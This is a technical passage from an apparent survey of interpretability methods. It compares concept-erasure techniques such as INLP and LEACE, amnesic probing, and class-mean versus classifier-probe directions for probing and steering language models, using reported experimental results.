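Even a linear score can still help tell two groups apart when their means are equal because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, equal means do not force the AUROC to 0.5. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is 1 for 75 per cent of members and −3 for the rest. Both means are 0, but a random member of the second group scores higher than a random member of the first 75 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

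The guarantee also holds only for the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is unpredictable overall but predictable among nurses. The truth directions of Bürger and colleagues show the same pattern. In a balanced dataset, the covariance between activation and truth is t_G, so erasing truth leaves the part of the signal that reverses under negation. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements can still predict truth from that part, and a later layer could recover truth for all statements by combining that part with polarity.

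### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT, an older language model trained to fill in masked words, needs to predict words. The researchers removed each of six properties from the final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so accuracy before removal was about 94 per cent.

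As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
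| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest result is that removing information about phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's word prediction, even though probes could predict the boundaries far better than chance. The removal took place just before the word-prediction layer, so no later transformer layer could have restored the information. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed information about phrase ends at other layers, the effect was largest at layer 6.

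The fall from 94 to 7 per cent is much weaker evidence about grammatical relations than it looks, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. For fine-grained parts of speech, the fall was 44 points larger with INLP than with random removal, so random damage cannot explain the difference.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it (p = 0.87), but they tested too few properties (six) to establish that there is none. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of decodability, since guessing the most common label gets 86 per cent for named entities and 11 per cent for grammatical relations. After subtracting the accuracy of guessing, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.77 with the fall in word accuracy. Ranking the properties by this fall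 also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. The phrase-boundary results are therefore better evidence than the missing correlation that decodability doesn't imply use.

To check whether INLP had removed too much, they gave the model the true label of the erased property and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8 per cent. They attribute the shortfall partly to the large number of directions removed. These results are hard to compare with the original model's accuracy, because retraining with the labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing was removed.

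The errors were also specific to part of speech, which would be unlikely if the removal had caused only general damage. With the words masked, removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 82 to 17 per cent for determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. In some sentences the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

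### Erasure at every layer

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on unmasked BERT with INLP and LEACE, editing one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, using INLP but subtracting the effect of removing random directions. Claims about where a model uses a feature therefore need to be checked with more than one removal method and against a control at each layer.

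If only one layer is edited, later layers may recover the feature from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes the activations in later layers, so they fitted the edits in order, computing each layer's activations with the earlier edits applied. Each fit used about 4 million tokens with automatically generated part-of-speech labels.

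The table gives the prediction error of four of the seven models tested, in bits per byte of text. SAL is an earlier method that removes the patterns by orthogonal projection. The last column gives the error when each token is predicted from its overall frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
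| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take the rise under LEACE as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They attribute the extra damage from SAL to the loss of other features, much as the projection that turned (f + n, n) into (0, n) removed n from the first coordinate along with f.

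LEACE itself probably causes some damage of this kind. After the edit, Pythia 12B and two other Pythia models predict text worse than a table of token frequencies does, though none of the LLaMA models do. A model that lost only part-of-speech information should do better than the table, because it could still use the rest of the context. The random control is also weak, because in a model with 4,096 coordinates, 17 random directions contain on average only 0.4 per cent of the variance, and the part-of-speech directions may contain much more.

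An oblique projection can lengthen activations, and at some layers repeated edits made them grow until the model's output was undefined. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still satisfies the zero-covariance condition, but it is no longer the smallest edit that does.

### Removal measured by a probe

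Some studies measure how a removal affects a probe instead of the model's output. Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each value of an ordered feature and took the three leading principal components of those averages. They then replaced a token's coordinates along these components with those of a token with a different value. For the indentation level of Python code in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.926 to 0.434, while replacing the coordinates along three random directions made almost no difference.

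Bassi and Tomar call this subspace ablation, although the edit is an interchange. It shows that the probe relies mainly on those three directions. A fixed probe will lose accuracy whenever an edit changes the coordinates it weights most, so one would have to fit a new probe to the edited activations to establish that the information is gone from the rest of the activation. They note that the test doesn't measure whether the model's own output depends on the subspace.

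### Features that correlate with the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that removal can make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores. Their proof assumes ideal conditions for the probe, where the activation has separate coordinates for the feature and the task, and the feature's coordinates are enough to classify it perfectly. A probe that maximises the margin between the classes will still give weight to the task coordinates if they help separate the examples closest to the boundary. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the task coordinates.

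They tested this with classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the feature, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. Removing the feature should then have no effect. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the feature was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever this feature correlated with the answer in the data used for INLP, removing it eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. By the logic of amnesic probing, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words.

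Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the feature being removed was sentence length. At the point where accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The projection had mixed length into the coordinates the classifier used, just as projecting out the filter mixed f into the second coordinate above.

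LEACE has the same problem when the features correlate. Suppose that a = (m, g), where the model's task depends only on m, both variables have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. To erase g completely, LEACE must also remove the part of m that correlates with g, which leaves (m − 0.6g, 0). The task's input now has a correlation of 0.8 with m instead of 1, so performance falls even though the model never used g. The ideal edit would leave (m, 0), but m still predicts g with an R² of 0.36, so INLP would continue and remove m too.

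Complete erasure is the wrong goal when the prompts confound the feature with the task, because it also removes features the task needs. Fitting the removal on balanced prompts, in which the feature and the task are uncorrelated, avoids this problem. A random-direction control does not detect the problem, because random directions are no more likely to remove the task's features than any other features.

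### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures for checking an edit before drawing conclusions from it. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity, which they measured with control tasks. A separate set of probes, trained on different data from those used to make the edit, measures both completeness and selectivity.

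For the removal of a property with two values, let q be the probability that the measuring probe gives to one of them. Completeness is the average of

1 − 2|q − 0.5|

It is 1 if the probe always gives both values equal probability and 0 if the probe is always certain. Selectivity compares the probe's predictions for another property before and after the edit, and is 1 if they stay the same.

Canby and colleagues studied how BERT chooses between singular and plural verbs. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the grammatical number of a different noun just before the verb. In the final layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A related method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, turning singular into plural. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity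 of 0.72.

Replacing a value is arguably more reliable than removing it, because a replacement has a natural meaning. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. An activation with number removed may therefore be unlike anything the model or the measuring probe has processed before.

The low completeness of INLP does not prove that information survived the removal. A score of 0.33 corresponds to a probe that gives one value a probability of about 83 per cent, but the score does not depend on whether that value is correct. A probe that gave the same probability to a value picked at random would have the same score, even if no information about the subject's number remained. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their probes were not trained on activations of this kind. Reporting the accuracy of a newly fitted probe alongside completeness would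 show whether information remained or the original probe was only assigning high probabilities without it.

### Interpreting the outcome

If a removal has no effect on the output, the researcher should first fit a new linear probe to the edited activations. A held-out R² above zero means the removal was incomplete. If the probe fails, the model may not use the feature at that layer, or it may hold the information in another form or place.

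A nonlinear probe on the same activations can test whether the information is present in another form, as the hidden-layer network did for gender. Redundancy is harder to rule out, because another token may hold a copy that later attention can retrieve. Removing either copy alone might then have no effect, even though removing both would lower performance. If removal at one token has no effect, it should therefore be repeated at all tokens together.

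Later layers can recover information that was removed from an earlier layer, and linear probes can detect this. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and then fitted probes to the layers above it. When the input words were unmasked, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal from higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. If later layers recover the information, a null result from removing it at an early layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, unless the researcher also removes it at every later layer.

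A large effect needs the same controls as an interchange, with random removals that match the original removal in rank and variance. The researcher can also restore the feature's average contribution, without retraining, by adding p(f − mean of f) to the erased activation, using the true label for f. If performance recovers, the loss of the feature explains most of the effect. If it does not, the removal probably damaged something else, or the model depended on variation around that average that the label does not capture.

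## Regression, classifier probes and class means compared on the same concepts

A few studies have run several methods of finding a direction on the same activations, and most of them compare the difference of class means with a classifier probe. Since the difference of means is a pattern and a classifier's weights form a filter, these studies also compare patterns with filters. An interchange in one study and an ablation in another can't show which method works better, because the models, prompts and concepts differ.

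### Sentiment

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in activations at the adjective in templated film reviews. They used five methods, which were class means, logistic regression, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the first principal component and K-means. For K-means, they sorted the activations into two clusters without labels and took the difference between the cluster centres.

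They measured the cosines and the accuracy on tokens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. To measure accuracy, they took the tokens from ordinary web text with the most extreme coordinates (the top and bottom 0.1 per cent) and asked GPT-4 whether each was positive or negative. They measured the effects of interchanges in Pythia-1.4b, at the best layer for each method.

| Method | Cosine with class means | Token accuracy | Change in logit difference, template reviews | Change in logit difference, real reviews | Answers reversed, real reviews |
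|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 1 | 80% | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 89% | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| First principal component | 0.946 | 81% | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 0.831 | 78% | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| DAS | 0.869 | 86% | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |

Class means and logistic regression gave almost the same direction in GPT-2 and almost the same effects in Pythia. The angle between the two directions was only 8 degrees, yet their accuracy on web text differed by nine points. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how much the activations vary along each direction. At 8 degrees, one unit vector has a component of 0.13 perpendicular to the other. If activations on web text vary ten times as much along that perpendicular direction as along the shared one, it contributes more to the coordinate than sentiment does. Two directions that give similar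 results on templates can therefore rank natural text quite differently.

DAS had by far the largest effects, but it had optimised its direction for the output. When Tigges and colleagues let it use more dimensions, the effect on template reviews stayed at 110 per cent, while the effect on real reviews fell to 43 per cent with two dimensions and 36 per cent with three. The extra dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the templates.

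### Truth

Class means and logistic regression differed much more in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to true and false statements on one topic, such as cities, and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The model saw two labelled examples and then had to label a new statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". When the new statement was false, they added the direction to the activations at the end of it. An effect of 0 means that the output did not change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones.

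| Training statements | LLaMA-2-13B, logistic | LLaMA-2-13B, class means | LLaMA-2-70B, logistic | LLaMA-2-70B, class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

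The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so these differences did not show up in accuracy. In the reverse test, which subtracted the direction from true statements, class means again had much larger effects in the 13B model. In the 70B model, both methods had effects close to 1.

Part of the gap may come from the length of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit so that it moved the probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. For class means, this edit is the difference Δ between the two means, while for a probe at an angle φ to Δ, it is the projection of Δ onto the probe's direction, with length |Δ|cos φ. If the model responds only to the part of an edit that lies along Δ, the probe's edit has cos²φ times the effect of the class-mean edit, or a quarter at 60 degrees.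 In that case, the test penalises the probe by one factor of cos φ for its angle and another for its shorter edit.

The last row of the table is a problem for the claim that these are truth directions. Its training set was text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, with no factual statements. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet its class-mean direction had almost the same effect in the 13B model as the one from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish test statements, but they still list the result as an open question. With such a correlation, an edit that makes a statement seem more plausible would also pass the test. The correlation is −0.89 for the negated versions of these statements, so repeating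 the interventions on them would help to distinguish truth from plausibility.

Higher accuracy did not always come with a larger effect either. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" set made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13B model it reduced the effect of the class-mean direction from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of which contained it. They scored detection by AUROC on new passages, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, they added the direction while the model followed an unrelated instruction, and another language model rated the response from 0 to 2 on each of concept presence, instruction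 following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts, without a model | 0.914 | not applicable |

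Class means and the probe were equally good at detection, but class means had more than twice the steering score. Both steered far worse than a prompt asking for the concept. The word-count baseline, a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs, shows that most of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training passages that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote those that did not. The two groups also had different mixtures of prose, code and mathematics, so the difference between class means includes differences in style and genre. Patterns, such as class means, are more sensitive to this confounding than filters are, so it is more surprising that class means had the better steering score.

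Edit length is again a possible explanation. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best, but each strength was a multiple of the largest coordinate they observed along the direction. If activations vary little along a probe's direction, all 14 edits are small.

AxBench's best-known claim is that sparse autoencoders steer worse than class means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, where they used labelled data to choose the autoencoder features and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method. Their result doesn't affect the comparison between class means and probes.

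### Steering with equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, dealt with the problem of edit size by comparing the steering effects of different directions at the same level of disturbance, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They tested a range of directions along the ridge path from filter to pattern, using the within-class covariance Σ_W in place of Σ. Their concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, and their models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

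For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the class-mean difference than the best direction for detection was. In a sweep over ten depths, the results were consistent with this in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. Some of the 59 may be ties, because the criterion also accepted cases where the two best regions coincided.

The pure class-mean difference was not always the best choice for steering. For sentiment, a direction part of the way along the path had a 27 to 56 per cent larger effect. This advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering, so it is weak evidence for choosing an intermediate penalty in general.

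The λ values are multiples of the average variance per coordinate within the classes. That variance is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so an unscaled penalty of λ = 1 gives almost the class-mean direction in LLaMA and is close to no penalty in Gemma.

### Reading and removal in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL

Removal tests can also give different results from probes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in models that handle both images and text, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They took the difference between the average vectors for text and for images, and removed it while the models worked on text alone. In a navigation task, the models had to say whether a list of steps led back to the starting point. In a control task, they had to evaluate a logical expression.

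In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the whole activation distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100 per cent accuracy at all 32 layers. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points.

This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the probe identified the task, while the edit tested whether the model could solve it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the probe could identify the task from words such as "left" and "true". A fairer probe used only navigation prompts and predicted whether the walk ended ahead of or behind the starting point. At layer 5 it was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing the more common answer.

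They also fitted probes to the coordinate along the removed direction alone. At layer 5 this probe identified the task perfectly, which they take as a sign that decodability and causal effect coincide there. But probes on random directions did nearly as well, and the removed direction did not beat them by more than about 1.5 standard deviations at any layer. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe on the removed direction was only 54 per cent accurate, against an average of 82.5 per cent for random directions. Yet removing that direction disrupted a spatial task more than removing any of 100 random ones.

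BAGEL has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. Zhang and colleagues subtracted half of the coordinate along each pathway's direction. In the generation pathway, accuracy fell 16.8 points further on spatial tasks than on control tasks. In the understanding pathway, it fell 10.9 points further on control tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant, although a probe on that direction had reached 73 per cent. Removing 16 dimensions from the understanding pathway lowered accuracy by 32.3 points on control tasks and 19.7 on spatial ones.

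The covariance of the activations partly explains this. In the understanding pathway, the direction nearly coincides with the leading principal component (absolute cosine above 0.85 in the layers tested), so removing it disturbs much more than spatial information. In the generation pathway the absolute cosine averages 0.42, but the edit was not purely spatial there either, since it also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points. Because halving a coordinate preserves its order across prompts, the lack of a selective effect does not show that the model does not use the information.

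### When the methods agree

A variant of the two-coordinate example shows why class means and classifiers sometimes agree. Let a = (f + n, n), where f is either +s or −s and n varies independently between −1 and 1. For every s, the class-mean difference points along (1, 0) and the least-squares filter points along (1, −1), as before.

A logistic regression without a penalty behaves differently. When it can separate the classes perfectly, its direction approaches the one with the widest margin, which joins the closest points of the two groups (counting the points in between their members). Here that direction is (1, −1) for s up to 2 and (s − 1, −1) for larger s:

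| s | Angle between classifier and class means | Angle between least-squares filter and class means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° |
| 2 | 45° | 45° |
| 5 | 14° | 45° |
| 10 | 6° | 45° |

When the groups are far apart compared with their own spread, every line from one to the other points in nearly the same direction, so the classifier's direction is close to that of the class means. The least-squares filter depends on the shape of the covariance within the classes and not on the distance between them, so wide separation doesn't have this effect on it. The filter matches the class means only if that covariance is simple, for example if the variance is equal in all directions. A large ridge penalty brings either method closer to the class means.

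This probably explains why logistic regression and class means agreed so closely on Tigges and colleagues' templates, where little varied apart from the adjective. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) also found close agreement at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B, for both honesty and compassion. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, which removes much of the variation within a class, and the two classes formed clearly separate clusters.

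This agreement does not hold when there are distractors. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal covariances in the two classes, logistic regression finds Σ_W⁻¹Δ. It therefore tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the distractors, as Fisher's discriminant does.

Directions along which the activations barely vary cause the other large divergence. With fewer prompts than coordinates, Σ_W has no inverse, and as λ approaches zero the ridge direction approaches the component of Δ orthogonal to all variation within the training classes. All training examples of a class have the same coordinate along this direction, so it separates the training data perfectly, but the separation may come largely from chance, as it did for the unpenalised birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues.

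### Where regression has an advantage over a classifier

Most of these comparisons use concepts with two values. To use a classifier on a numerical feature, you have to group its values into categories, which discards information. For example, Zhang and colleagues also probed how far from the starting point each walk ended. They split the 250 distances at the median and trained a logistic regression to predict "near" or "far", so walks just beyond the median had the same label as walks far beyond it.

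The loss is easy to calculate for a normally distributed feature f with variance 1. Let the label be +1 above the median and −1 below it. If the activation is fp plus independent noise, its covariance with the label is

p·E|f| = p·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80p

Splitting f at its median still gives the correct direction on average, but the resulting label explains only 2/π, or 64 per cent, as much of the variance as f itself. For a weak feature, 250 prompts labelled this way determine the pattern about as precisely as 159 prompts with the original values of f.

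Regression can also show that a model represents a number only coarsely. Suppose birth years are spread evenly over a century and the activations contain only a flag for the second half. A classifier trained to separate the two halves would be 100 per cent accurate. A regression predicting the year would have an R² of 0.75, but its predictions would take only two values.

Another advantage of regression is that the length of its pattern has units, so a researcher can steer by a chosen number of years. The length of a classifier's weight vector has no such meaning, and without a penalty it grows indefinitely if the classes are separable. For an inherently categorical feature, regression has none of these advantages, and a classifier's probabilities are usually more useful than a regression's predictions.

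### Choosing a method

A practical reason to start with a fit is that it takes fewer model runs than ablation. One run per prompt saves the activations at all layers, so probing 32 layers with 250 prompts takes 250 runs. Ablating one direction at each layer separately takes 8,000 runs, and adding 22 random directions per layer as controls brings the total to 184,000.

| Method | Quantity optimised | Result | Question answered | Data and model runs | Commonest false conclusion |
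|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward regression | Squared error in the activations | A pattern for each feature | How does the average activation change with each feature, holding the others fixed? | Labelled prompts with balanced features; one run each | A low R² means that the feature is unimportant |
| Backward regression | Squared error in the feature, usually with a penalty | A filter and a held-out R² | How well can a linear reader predict the number? | Labelled prompts, with whole groups held out; one run each | Large weights show where the model stores the feature |
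| Classifier probe | Classification loss, usually with a penalty | A filter, a threshold and held-out accuracy | Can a linear reader tell the categories apart? | As for backward regression, with categories as labels | High accuracy means that the model uses the feature |
| Class-mean difference | Squared error in the activations, for a two-valued label | A pattern | How do the average activations of the two groups differ? | Two groups matched on everything else; one run per prompt | The named concept is the only cause of the difference |
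| Interchange | None for a given direction; the effect on the output in DAS | A change in the output | Does the output follow when the coordinate takes its value from another input? | Matched pairs; a base, a source and an edited run per pair, plus controls | A large effect means that the model normally uses this direction |
| Ablation | None for a simple projection; the size of the edit in LEACE | A change in performance | Does the model need the coordinate's variation for this task? | An unedited and an edited run per prompt, plus controls and a newly fitted probe | No effect means that the model does not use the feature |
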